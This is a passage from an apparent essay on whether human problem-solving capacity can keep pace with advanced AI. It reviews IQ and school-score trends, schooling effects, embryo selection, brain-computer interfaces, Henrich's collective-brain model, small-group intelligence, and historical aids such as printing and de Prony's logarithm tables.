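Norway has some of the best data on the reversal, because its armed forces test nearly all young men. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* gives average scores of 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975 and 99.7 for those born in 1991. One explanation for the decline was that less able parents were having more children. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers, a method they explain in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019). Differences in who has children change the mix of families, but younger brothers do not on average inherit worse genes than older ones. If genes caused the decline, scores should fall across families but stay level within them.

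A simple comparison of brothers showed scores rising and then falling, though the fall was much smaller than the fall across families. Bratsberg and Rogeberg then corrected for three complications: the brothers of high scorers tend to score closer to average, the disadvantage of being a later-born brother can change over time, and in the later years men with missing scores tended to have low-scoring brothers. After these corrections, the trends within and across families were nearly the same. Scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them before 1975, then fell by 0.33 and 0.34. Something in the environment had changed, but the study could not show what.

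The test itself may explain part of the rise and later fall in Norwegian scores. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, point out that the test has stayed the same since 1954. The rise came mainly from puzzles with figures, and the fall came mainly from the word and number tests. They attribute neither to general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites a suggestion that the word list has become dated and that young men now leave arithmetic to their devices. Dated words can lower recruits' scores without any drop in their intelligence.

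The same review describes turning points in Denmark and Finland, and reports that the earlier Danish gains were concentrated among low scorers. Such gains barely raise scores at the top of the distribution, where the people who check the most advanced AI systems will probably come from.

Elsewhere, score trends are mixed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites reviews that found falling scores in 13 countries, while a review mentioned by Reason found that American scores kept rising at the old rate until 2014. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis that runs to 2025, puts the annual change between −0.11 and +0.30 points, depending on the ability. It also notes that tests from different decades often don't measure quite the same thing.

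School tests give more reason for concern. In the 2025 round of PISA, its tests of 15-year-olds, the OECD (2026) recorded the lowest averages ever in reading and mathematics for its members, which are mostly rich countries. Reading had fallen by 28 points since 2015, or about one and a half years of learning. PISA originally set its scale so that one SD was 100 points, so this decline was faster than the rise in IQ scores known as the Flynn effect. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics fell by 22 points in OECD countries but by only 8 in other education systems.

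Part of the fall may reflect lower effort. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that the share of "hasty reading", which is fast but inaccurate, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 percent. Science scores also held steady after 2022. But the students tested in 2025 will be 40 and in mid-career in 2050, and they are starting from a lower level than students did ten years earlier.

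Adults have not done much better. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, compared the reading and mathematical skills of people aged 16 to 65 with results from about a decade earlier. Literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark and stagnated or fell elsewhere. Finland and Denmark had both reported falling scores among conscripts, so a decline on one kind of test doesn't imply a decline on another.

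### What another year of school adds

Education is the best-supported way to raise test scores on purpose. People with more schooling score higher, but that alone proves little, because children who score well also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, all from studies designed to separate the two effects:

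| Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People who had similar scores when young but then spent different lengths of time in school | 1.2 |
| People schooled before and after a law that lengthened compulsory education | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The largest estimate is the least useful for predicting adult ability. The children in those studies were about ten years old on average, and nobody had followed them into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered reading, arithmetic or science, which the children had just been taught. A year of school added 6.2 points on these tests and 3.8 on the others. So standard tests partly measure what schools teach, but schooling also raised scores on tests that didn't cover those subjects.

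The two smaller estimates come mainly from adults, some of them in their seventies or older. In the comparisons that control for earlier scores, the benefit shrank with age, from about 2.2 points per year of school at 18 to 0.5 at 83. The estimate from changes in the law applies to people who would otherwise have left school early, and may be too high for those who go on to university anyway.

If a country added two years to everyone's education, average IQ scores would rise by about two to four points, at 1.2 to 2.1 points per year. This assumes that the gains from successive years add up, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob said no rigorous study had tested. They also knew of no study showing that the extra points themselves improve people's work or health. Two more years in school would mean two fewer years of work, unless people retired later.

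### Selecting embryos

Embryo selection is the most direct attempt to raise ability through genes. A couple has several embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory calculates a polygenic score for each, and the couple transfers the one with the highest score. The expected gain is

gain = expected maximum of n draws × within-family SD of the predictor

The first term is the expected distance, in SDs, between the best of n embryos and their average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The second term measures how widely the predictions vary among embryos from the same parents. If the score correlates at r with test results, predictions across the whole population have an SD of 15 × r IQ points. About half of the genetic variance lies between full siblings, so the SD within a family is smaller by a factor of √2.

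A polygenic score by Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) explained up to 5.2 percent of the variance in intelligence-test results, a correlation of about 0.23. For five embryos, the calculation is:

within-family SD = 15 × 0.23 / √2 = 2.4 points

gain = 1.16 × 2.4 = 2.8 points

With ten embryos the gain would be 3.7 points, and with a hundred about 6. Twenty times as many embryos only doubles the gain, because the highest score in a group rises very slowly as the group grows. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated a similar gain of about 2.5 points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*.

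The real gain from a score of this accuracy would probably be smaller. The highest-scoring embryo may not lead to a birth, and the couple must then use the next one. Part of the correlation comes from the environment parents provide, which embryos from the same couple would share. Scores developed in Europeans predict less well for people of other ancestry.

Better predictors could raise the gain considerably. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a within-family standard deviation of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. That gain requires a predictor that captures nearly all of the relevant genetic differences, so it is close to the maximum for a single round of selection.

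Companies already sell the service. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering to screen up to 100 embryos for as much as $50,000, promising a gain of more than six points. That matches the calculation above, but few couples produce close to that many embryos. Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began marketing intelligence predictions for embryos in 2025, and Herasight claims its predictor is much more accurate. If the correlation were twice as high, selecting from five embryos would yield about 5.6 points. Many geneticists remain opposed. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening of embryos, even for disease.

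Even at the higher accuracy, embryo selection would barely change the national average. IVF accounts for roughly one in forty American births. If all parents using IVF chose the best of five embryos and their children gained 2.8 points each, the average for that year's newborns would rise by 0.07 points.

A small rise in the average score can greatly increase the share of very high scorers. Among the selected children, a gain of 2.8 points would raise the share who score above 145 by roughly three-quarters. This would matter if a few exceptional people did most of the important work, but the selected children would still be a small share of each generation unless far more parents used IVF.

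### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface would avoid the wait for a new generation. Electrodes record brain activity, and software translates it into text, speech or cursor movement. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words per minute, although it got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) achieved about 97 percent accuracy with another patient, at roughly half that speed.

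People normally talk at about 150 words per minute, so these devices restore much of an ability paralysis had taken away but would slow down anyone who can speak. They also transmit words the user has already chosen, so they don't help with choosing them. Stimulating the brain might do more. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported that epilepsy patients remembered images about a third better when electrodes stimulated the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The study was small, its participants already had electrodes for medical reasons, and better recall of pictures is very different from better reasoning.

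Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the brain would soon limit the benefit of faster interfaces. They estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten keystrokes per second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. They obtain similar rates for tasks as different as playing Tetris and memorising cards, even though the senses take in around a billion bits per second. If thought limits the rate, a faster connection between brain and computer would add little.

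Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does, such as continuously controlling the muscles. This omission makes the estimate less reliable for the brain as a whole, but it matters less for deliberate reasoning. Bits also don't measure the quality of thought. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about five bits, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. Similarly, a scientist's ideas could become far better while the rate stayed at 10 bits per second.

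Reading speed limits people more when they check AI's work than when they come up with ideas. A person reading 250 words per minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, about the length of a long novel. Checking usually takes longer than reading, so one person can check only a small part of what many AI systems together produce in a day. A more able reviewer might miss fewer errors but would not read many times faster.

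### A child born in 2027

Interventions before birth or in childhood take decades to affect research. A child born in 2027 will be 23 in 2050, about the age when people begin research training, and will probably have little influence over a laboratory or a ministry before the 2060s. Even on the slow assumption, AI may have advanced a long way by 2050. If METR's time horizon doubled only every 33 months, it would double about eight times between 2027 and 2050. AI that could handle a one-week task in 2027 would then be able to handle a task of more than six working years by 2050. The surveyed experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, three years before the child would be ready to begin research training.

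The workforce changes more slowly still. Suppose every child born from 2027 onwards scored eight IQ points higher, about what the Flynn effect would add in thirty years at its average rate. If people worked from age 23 to 63, only about a quarter of the workforce in 2060 would have been born in 2027 or later, and the workforce's average score would have risen by two points.

School reforms work sooner than embryo selection. A reform that reaches 15-year-olds in 2027 could affect research by the late 2030s, and reversing the recent fall in reading might help more by then than any form of selection. But if human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the people who will have to deal with it are already adults, and most have finished their education.

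## How population size and contact affect what a society can do

What people can do together may change even if their individual abilities hardly do, because it also depends on how many people there are and what they learn from one another. According to the collective brain hypothesis, these two factors largely determine how inventive a society is, and they matter more than how clever its individual members are.

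The hypothesis builds on the idea of cumulative culture. People who copy a skill usually do it a little worse than the person they learned from, but occasionally someone does it better. If others copy the better version, improvements accumulate over generations until the skill is beyond what anyone could invent alone. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the example of the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools, four of which they made only for that purpose.

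### How a skill survives copying

Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making nets, from generation to generation. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, but their attempts vary, and a lucky few do better than the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of them. On average, skill changes in each generation by

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

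- a is the typical loss in copying. It is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching.
- b is the spread of the attempts. It is large when learners make very different mistakes.
- N is the number of learners who are in contact with one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve Henrich uses for the attempts.

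In the formula, the best person in a group of N people is ahead of the average by about b × ln N, which gives learners who copy the best a head start. They lose an average of a − 0.577b in copying, so the skill improves if the head start is larger than this loss. A wide spread of mistakes helps because it includes more lucky ones.

Suppose a is eight times b. The skill holds steady when the change is zero:

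ln N = 8 − 0.577 = 7.42, so N = about 1,700

If the group shrinks to 500 learners, ln N is 6.21 and the average falls by 1.2b each generation. At this level of difficulty, only about one attempt in 3,000 beats the original, so a group of 500 would wait about six generations for one improvement.

Harder skills need much larger groups to sustain them. If a is seven times b, about 600 learners are enough, but if a is nine times b, the group needs about 4,600. A shrinking group should therefore lose its hardest skills first, while easier ones survive or keep improving.

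### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. In the archaeological record, bone tools became rarer from 8,000 years ago and vanished by about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared around the same time, and Europeans found that the Tasmanians refused to eat fish.

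Henrich puts N at 800 to 1,000 out of an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians, because children don't count as learners and men and women practised different skills. He illustrates the effect of isolation with a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000. By his formula, the larger group can sustain skills for which a is up to 8.9 times b, and the smaller group only up to 7.5 times, so skills between those two limits would decay. The Tasmanians' stone tools meanwhile improved slightly, as the model predicts for easier skills.

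Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute nearly all of this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. The fish bones are also doubtful evidence, since another archaeologist has suggested they came from seals' stomachs.

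Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that critics should consider the whole set of skills to which bone tools belonged, though they leave Tasmania for a separate paper. Some of the tools were probably used to sew warm clothing, which the Tasmanians also lacked when Europeans arrived. That is plausible, but clothes and nets rarely survive in the ground, so archaeologists can't easily show that the Tasmanians once had them.

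Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego is stronger because it holds even if the Tasmanians never had the missing tools. The Fuegians lived in a similar but colder climate and hunted similar animals, yet they had bows, nets, sewn capes and barbed spears. They also had at least twice the population and regular contact with peoples to the north. But the two places may differ in many ways besides population, and neither case shows which difference mattered.

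### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common, larger groups are not reliably more skilled. Henrich's paper had already considered the case where people copy the most skilled person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole formula by p, so skills change more slowly, but the group size needed to sustain them stays the same.

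The objection therefore matters only if people almost never learn from someone more skilled than their parents, and fieldwork suggests that they do learn from such people. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most things from a parent, but Henrich and colleagues point out that young Aka men learn from great elephant hunters. The Aka also adopted the crossbow too recently to have inherited it from their ancestors. The shape of the curve is a smaller problem. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, an earlier paper by Vaesen, found that the result also holds with an ordinary bell curve, though shrinking groups then run a somewhat lower risk of losing skills.

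Vaesen and colleagues argue more convincingly that people can adapt when a skill declines. If fishers who used to net 100 fish a day now catch only 90, they might practise more, eat something else or accept the smaller catch, without having to give up nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools fail completely when one part is missing, so people who forget how to make bowstrings lose bows altogether. Each description fits some technologies, so the model probably applies better to bows than to nets.

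### Islands, foragers and cities

Islands offer a cleaner test, because the sea limits contact and makes populations easier to define. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies at about the time of early European contact. Four of them show both the trend and the exceptions:

| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of fishing tool |
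|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
| Yap | 4,800 | high | 43 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

Between the two extremes, each tenfold increase in population goes with about twice as many kinds of tool. The Trobriand Islands had far fewer kinds than their population and contact would suggest. Ten societies are too few to separate the effect of contact from that of population size.

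Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar link between population and tools in 40 farming and herding societies, even after allowing for the risk that food supplies would fail. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no link. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation. Two supported population size as an explanation, and four of the other six found that only environmental risk mattered. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who spend more time practising. Specialisation could explain a link between population and tools without Henrich's mechanism.

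Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies of hunter-gatherers measured the wrong populations. The model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, and groups that trade and intermarry share it far beyond their own camp. For example, one dataset treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate societies, although they married one another and held rituals together. The population figures are also unreliable. The source used for most of the studies lists 360 people for one Californian group, while another source lists 3,900.

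These faults are serious enough that the negative results provide little evidence about the theory. They also make the theory harder to test, because its defenders can explain away any negative result unless someone measures in advance how many people actually share knowledge. Few researchers have managed to do this outside islands.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) found that an American city twice as large as another produces about 2.4 times as many patents (a scaling exponent of about 1.27). Inventive people also move to big cities, so contact between residents can account for only part of the difference.

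### Group size in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 2013, Derex, Beugin and colleagues put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Each group first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if made well. Before each new attempt, players could see scores and look at how one other member had made an item. Small groups often lost the ability to make the net and fell back on the arrowhead, while larger groups tended to keep both skills and improve them.

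Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex and colleagues replied that studying the group and studying the individual answer different questions. The distinction matters because a group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include someone who still makes a good net, even if its members are no better on average. That may be enough for a society if the others can find that person.

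Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, also found an advantage for larger groups in an experiment where 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles. But Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite in a larger experiment. They had 543 students make paper planes over eight "generations". Each student examined the planes of one, two or four predecessors and then built one. By the last generation, planes flew 1.21 metres further when students had one predecessor, 0.22 metres further when they had two, and 0.23 metres less far when they had four.

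Students with four predecessors saw better planes at the start, so they had more to learn from. But they copied less accurately, perhaps because they couldn't keep four designs in mind. Unlike the players in the fishing-net game, they also had to look at every plane, including the bad ones. The experiments are compatible if a larger group helps only when people can tell who is worth copying and ignore the rest. On the internet, where people can learn from far more than four others, most of the effort goes into finding the right person to learn from.

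### Why some separation helps

Even when people can easily identify the best solution, too much contact can hinder a group's problem-solving. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), people combined ingredients into a virtual medicine. The best medicines required products from two lines of development. In fully connected groups, everyone could see everyone else's results, so they copied the early leader and abandoned the other line. In partly connected groups of the same size, subgroups followed different lines for a while and later combined what they had found. Some of these partly connected groups developed complex medicines that no fully connected group produced.

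Whether separation between groups helps depends on the problem. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups searching for good solutions and found that well-connected ones did better at first and worse in the long run. Mason and Watts (2012) ran a similar test with real people online, and the well-connected groups did better. Separation helps when early success is misleading, or when the best answer combines ideas that take time to mature. When a problem has one good answer that anyone can recognise, separation mostly slows its spread.

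Research may need both separate work and contact between groups. A field keeps pursuing more approaches when laboratories follow their own for several years and then publish than when everyone switches to the latest best result.

### Population and technology over a million years

The economist Michael Kremer extended the argument about population size to all of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). An invention can serve a million people as well as a thousand, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population should have faster technological progress. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until food ran short. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size.

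Kremer tested this with population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found roughly

population growth in percent per year = 0.52 × population in billions

For the one billion people alive around 1800, this gives about half a percent a year, close to the actual rate. The relation fails after the 1960s. Today's population of over eight billion should be growing by more than 4 percent a year, but it is growing by less than 1 percent. Kremer expected such a break, because people eventually have fewer children as they become richer. Population growth is then no longer a measure of how fast technology is improving.

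He also used the rising seas at the end of the ice age as a natural experiment, since they separated regions that had until then shared much of their technology. By about 1500, the larger regions had pulled ahead. Europe, Asia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. On small Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out.

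Tasmania fits the pattern less well. It had 4,000 people on 67,800 square kilometres, or 0.06 per square kilometre, about twice the density of mainland Australia, though much of the mainland is desert. The comparison covers only five regions, so differences in climate, crops and animals could produce the same ranking. The figures for early populations are largely guesswork, which also weakens the long time series. Kremer's results make it plausible that population size mattered over thousands of years, but they cannot show how much a larger population adds over thirty years.

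### Innovation without geniuses

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that inventions come less from exceptional individuals than from ordinary learning in a large network. New ideas arise through lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. When the necessary ideas are circulating, somebody will probably combine them. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, reached the theory of natural selection independently, after both had read Thomas Malthus on population.

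In their account, how often this happens depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn and how much they differ. Increasing one of these can reduce another. Schools that teach everyone the same method well make learning more accurate but reduce variety, and Derex and Boyd found that contact can also reduce variety.

Muthukrishna and Henrich also think that a richer stock of ideas makes each person cleverer. People who grow up with numbers, maps and written arguments learn habits of thought that nobody could work out alone, which might explain part of the Flynn effect, the rise in individual test scores. If so, adding that rise to the growth of the collective brain would count some of the gain twice.

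The theory is persuasive as a general picture but hard to disprove, because nearly any burst of invention follows some increase in contact, learning or variety, and the theory doesn't yet specify how much of each a society needs.

### Intelligence in small groups

Most joint work happens in teams, where the number of people matters less than how they work together. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether some teams are generally more capable than others, as some people are. They gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor explained about 43 percent of the variation in performance and also predicted how well groups did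 on a later, more complex task.

This factor correlated only weakly with the average member's intelligence (0.15) and the most intelligent member's (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

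Other researchers soon questioned both the factor and its causes. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the published data and found only weak support for a general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three new studies with 312 people. In their data, the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women made a difference.

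The largest analysis so far, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports the original study. The researchers combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a robust general factor and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Two of them had also worked on the 2010 study, so an independent analysis would be useful. The groups were mostly strangers doing short tasks that needed little expertise. Teams that check an AI system's work need specialist knowledge, which good conversation can't replace.

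### What more people and more contact can still add

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates the world population at 8.2 billion and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In Henrich's formula, each doubling of N adds about 0.69b to the change in skill per generation. A band of 1,000 people would have to double about 23 times to reach today's world population, and the projected growth from now to the peak is about a third of one more doubling.

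A large population can keep improving its skills after it stops growing, because the formula gives a rate of change. Harder skills will raise *a* and slow that progress. Population growth has been one reason progress sped up, and that reason is disappearing.

Contact has a little more room to grow. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that six billion people used the internet and 2.2 billion did not. Connecting everyone would increase the number of users by about 37 percent, or half a doubling. The real gain could be larger, because better translation would help the many people online who can't read the language in which most research appears. It could be smaller if worldwide contact leads everyone to copy the same few sources.

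The largest untapped source of inventors may be people who never get the chance to invent. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. They estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. That increase is far larger than population growth can offer, but most of the additional inventors would be people who are children now or not yet born.

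A country can raise N much faster for a narrow skill, because N counts only the people who practise it. Suppose 2,000 people in the world could competently examine an advanced AI system for dangerous behaviour. Training another 2,000 would double N, which has the same effect in the formula as doubling the world's population would for a skill that everyone practises, and it could take a few years instead of a century. The experiments also suggest having separate teams examine the same system and compare notes only afterwards, so that one team's early mistake is less likely to spread to the others.

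## How tools and organised inquiry extended joint problem-solving

Larger and better-connected societies have more knowledge to draw on, but their members have the same mental limits as anyone else. Most people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. They forget details, change stories as they pass them on, make errors in long calculations and overlook their own mistakes. Over the last five thousand years people have invented ways around each of these weaknesses, and these inventions explain much of what societies can do now that early farmers could not.

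### Storing and copying

The earliest known writing was used for bookkeeping. Around 3300 BC, officials in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk began pressing signs into clay to record grain, beer, sheep and workers. Most surviving tablets from this period are accounts, and most of the others are word lists, probably for training scribes. Written stories and hymns came centuries later. An official who handed out rations to hundreds of workers could not remember every delivery. Tablets let an institution keep track of debts for longer than anyone worked there, and let officials check one another's work.

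A written record is of little use to people who can't get hold of it, and copying by hand was slow and added new mistakes. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) quotes Thomas Platter, a Swiss schoolmaster, who recalled a school of the early 1500s where nine graduates lectured at the same time in the same room. None of them had a printed book, so they had to dictate each text before explaining it. Gutenberg had set up the first press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

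Dittmar compared cities where printers set up presses in the 1400s with otherwise similar cities where they did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew 60 percent faster. Printers might have picked cities that were about to grow, so he also used distance from Mainz to predict which cities got a press early. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to print, and the technique spread as they and their successors moved to other towns. Distance from Mainz had not predicted city growth before printing. This second comparison also showed a large effect of presses on growth.

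Ports with presses gained most, which fits Dittmar's explanation. Printers sold hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. Books were heavy and easily damaged, and moving them about 360 kilometres could add 20 percent to their price, so the benefits stayed largely local. In a preliminary follow-up, Dittmar and Seabold found that cities grew more where printers produced more books for business education.

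The growth of cities is an indirect measure of problem-solving. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and a city with a press may have gained people that other towns lost. Economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income per person in Europe as a whole. Printing also did less for skills hard to put into words. Dittmar notes that industrial techniques spread mainly when skilled workers moved. The earliest known printed instructions for casting type date from 1540. In Henrich's model of how skills survive copying, print reduces the loss of skill far more for arithmetic than for metalwork.

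### Calculating

Europeans did much of their arithmetic by moving counters on a board until about 1800, when most switched to written calculation with Hindu-Arabic numerals. In this system the position of a digit shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, so people can multiply large numbers on paper by a few fixed rules. Written calculation also helps people work together because it leaves every step for someone else to check, whereas each move on a counting board erases the previous step.

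Logarithms made the work easier still. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Logarithms*, an article from 1797, explains that their inventors wanted to replace multiplication and division with addition and subtraction. They used the rule

log(a × b) = log a + log b

To multiply two numbers, a navigator looked up their logarithms in a table, added them, and found the number whose logarithm was that sum. John Napier worked on the theory of logarithms for twenty years before publishing it in 1614 (Roegel, 2012, *Napier's ideal construction of the logarithms*). Everyone who bought a table could reuse calculations that somebody else had done, a point Peaucelle (2012) makes about tables in general.

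The economist William Nordhaus measures the gains from computing machines against a person who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power then grew by 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Over 61 years, that rate gives an increase of about 400 billion times. A later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), puts the total gain over hand calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used.

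The range is so wide partly because no single test can compare adding up a ledger with running a modern program, so Nordhaus had to link a series of different tests. He also left out software and networks. The trend has continued since, although Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. No other contribution to human problem-solving has grown by anything close to even the lowest figure in Nordhaus's range.

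### De Prony's logarithm factory

Long before electronic computers, people could speed up calculation by organising it well. The best-known example began in revolutionary France in 1793. The metric reform divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, so the government needed new trigonometric tables. It asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran the national land survey, for the largest and most accurate mathematical tables ever made.

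In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, which he read to the French Academy of Sciences in 1824, de Prony recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish the tables by the usual methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the passage on dividing the work of making pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

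His plan relied on the method of differences, which a table of squares can illustrate:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 21 | 2 |
| 11 | 121 | 23 | 2 |
| 12 | 144 | 25 | 2 |
| 13 | 169 | 27 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap to the next square, and the second difference is the gap to the next first difference. A worker who receives only the top row can fill in the rest by addition, without knowing what a square is. For example, 100 + 21 = 121, then 21 + 2 = 23, then 121 + 23 = 144. The differences between logarithms never become exactly constant, but after several rounds of subtraction they change so little that workers can treat them as constant over a short stretch of the table.

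Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and decided how many digits each column needed. Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to work out the starting rows. The logarithms of numbers from 10,000 to 200,000 needed 950 starting points, one for every 200 numbers. Everyone else added and subtracted, and de Prony says each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day. The tables contained about 2.3 million numbers, at most 1 percent of which came directly from the formulas.

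De Prony remembered 70 or 80 people doing the additions, but Roegel searched the staff lists and concluded in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011) that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. Two or three of them may have been hairdressers who lost their work because of the Revolution, though in a popular story they all were.

Roegel estimates the whole job at about 8,000 working days. At 300 days a year, it would have taken one person 27 years, but sixteen people could do it in 500 days. Splitting the job up shortened the wait and saved the time of the few people who understood the mathematics, although the amount of arithmetic stayed the same. Adrien-Marie Legendre, one of the mathematicians, could have done any step himself but not all of them, and most of the workers doing the sums could never have chosen the formulas.

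Checking was the weak point. Two teams did every calculation separately so that a mistake by one would show up as a disagreement, but Roegel found mistakes that had got through. In one case, a worker added 3,525 to 858,338 and got 862,863, which is 1,000 too many. The other team had the right total on that page, yet its next page starts with the wrong one. Roegel thinks the workers probably introduced the wrong figure secretly, and twelve pages of results remained uncorrected. In the sine table, both sets contain the same miscopied digit, although it affects only the last of 22 decimal places.

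Edward Sang, a Scottish mathematician who made his own tables, suspected this kind of collusion though he had never seen the French manuscripts. In *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, he describes a safer check, calculating each logarithm by two independent routes. Repeating the same procedure catches slips but not errors in the procedure itself.

Some parts of the job could not be divided in this way. Roegel notes that the instructions left much unspecified, even how workers should round figures when adding, and that de Prony probably realised this too late. Nobody in the workshop could settle whether the tables were worth having, either. Printing stopped when France's paper money collapsed, and the full tables never appeared in print. Britain considered sharing the cost but withdrew in 1824, probably because of the expense and because British users still measured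 angles in ordinary degrees.

Work divides well when people can do the pieces without much contact and somebody can check each piece easily. Calculating logarithm tables met both conditions, but designing a large computer program often meets neither. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed such a project at IBM, warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and the number of pairs who may have to talk to each other grows much faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 1,225 among fifty.

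Better checking can allow more work to be divided among people. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, which set out to decide some 22 million questions about which simple algebraic laws imply which others. A program called Lean checked the proofs line by line, so volunteers could work together without having to trust strangers' work. People still had to choose the questions and find ideas for the hard cases.

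### Finding errors

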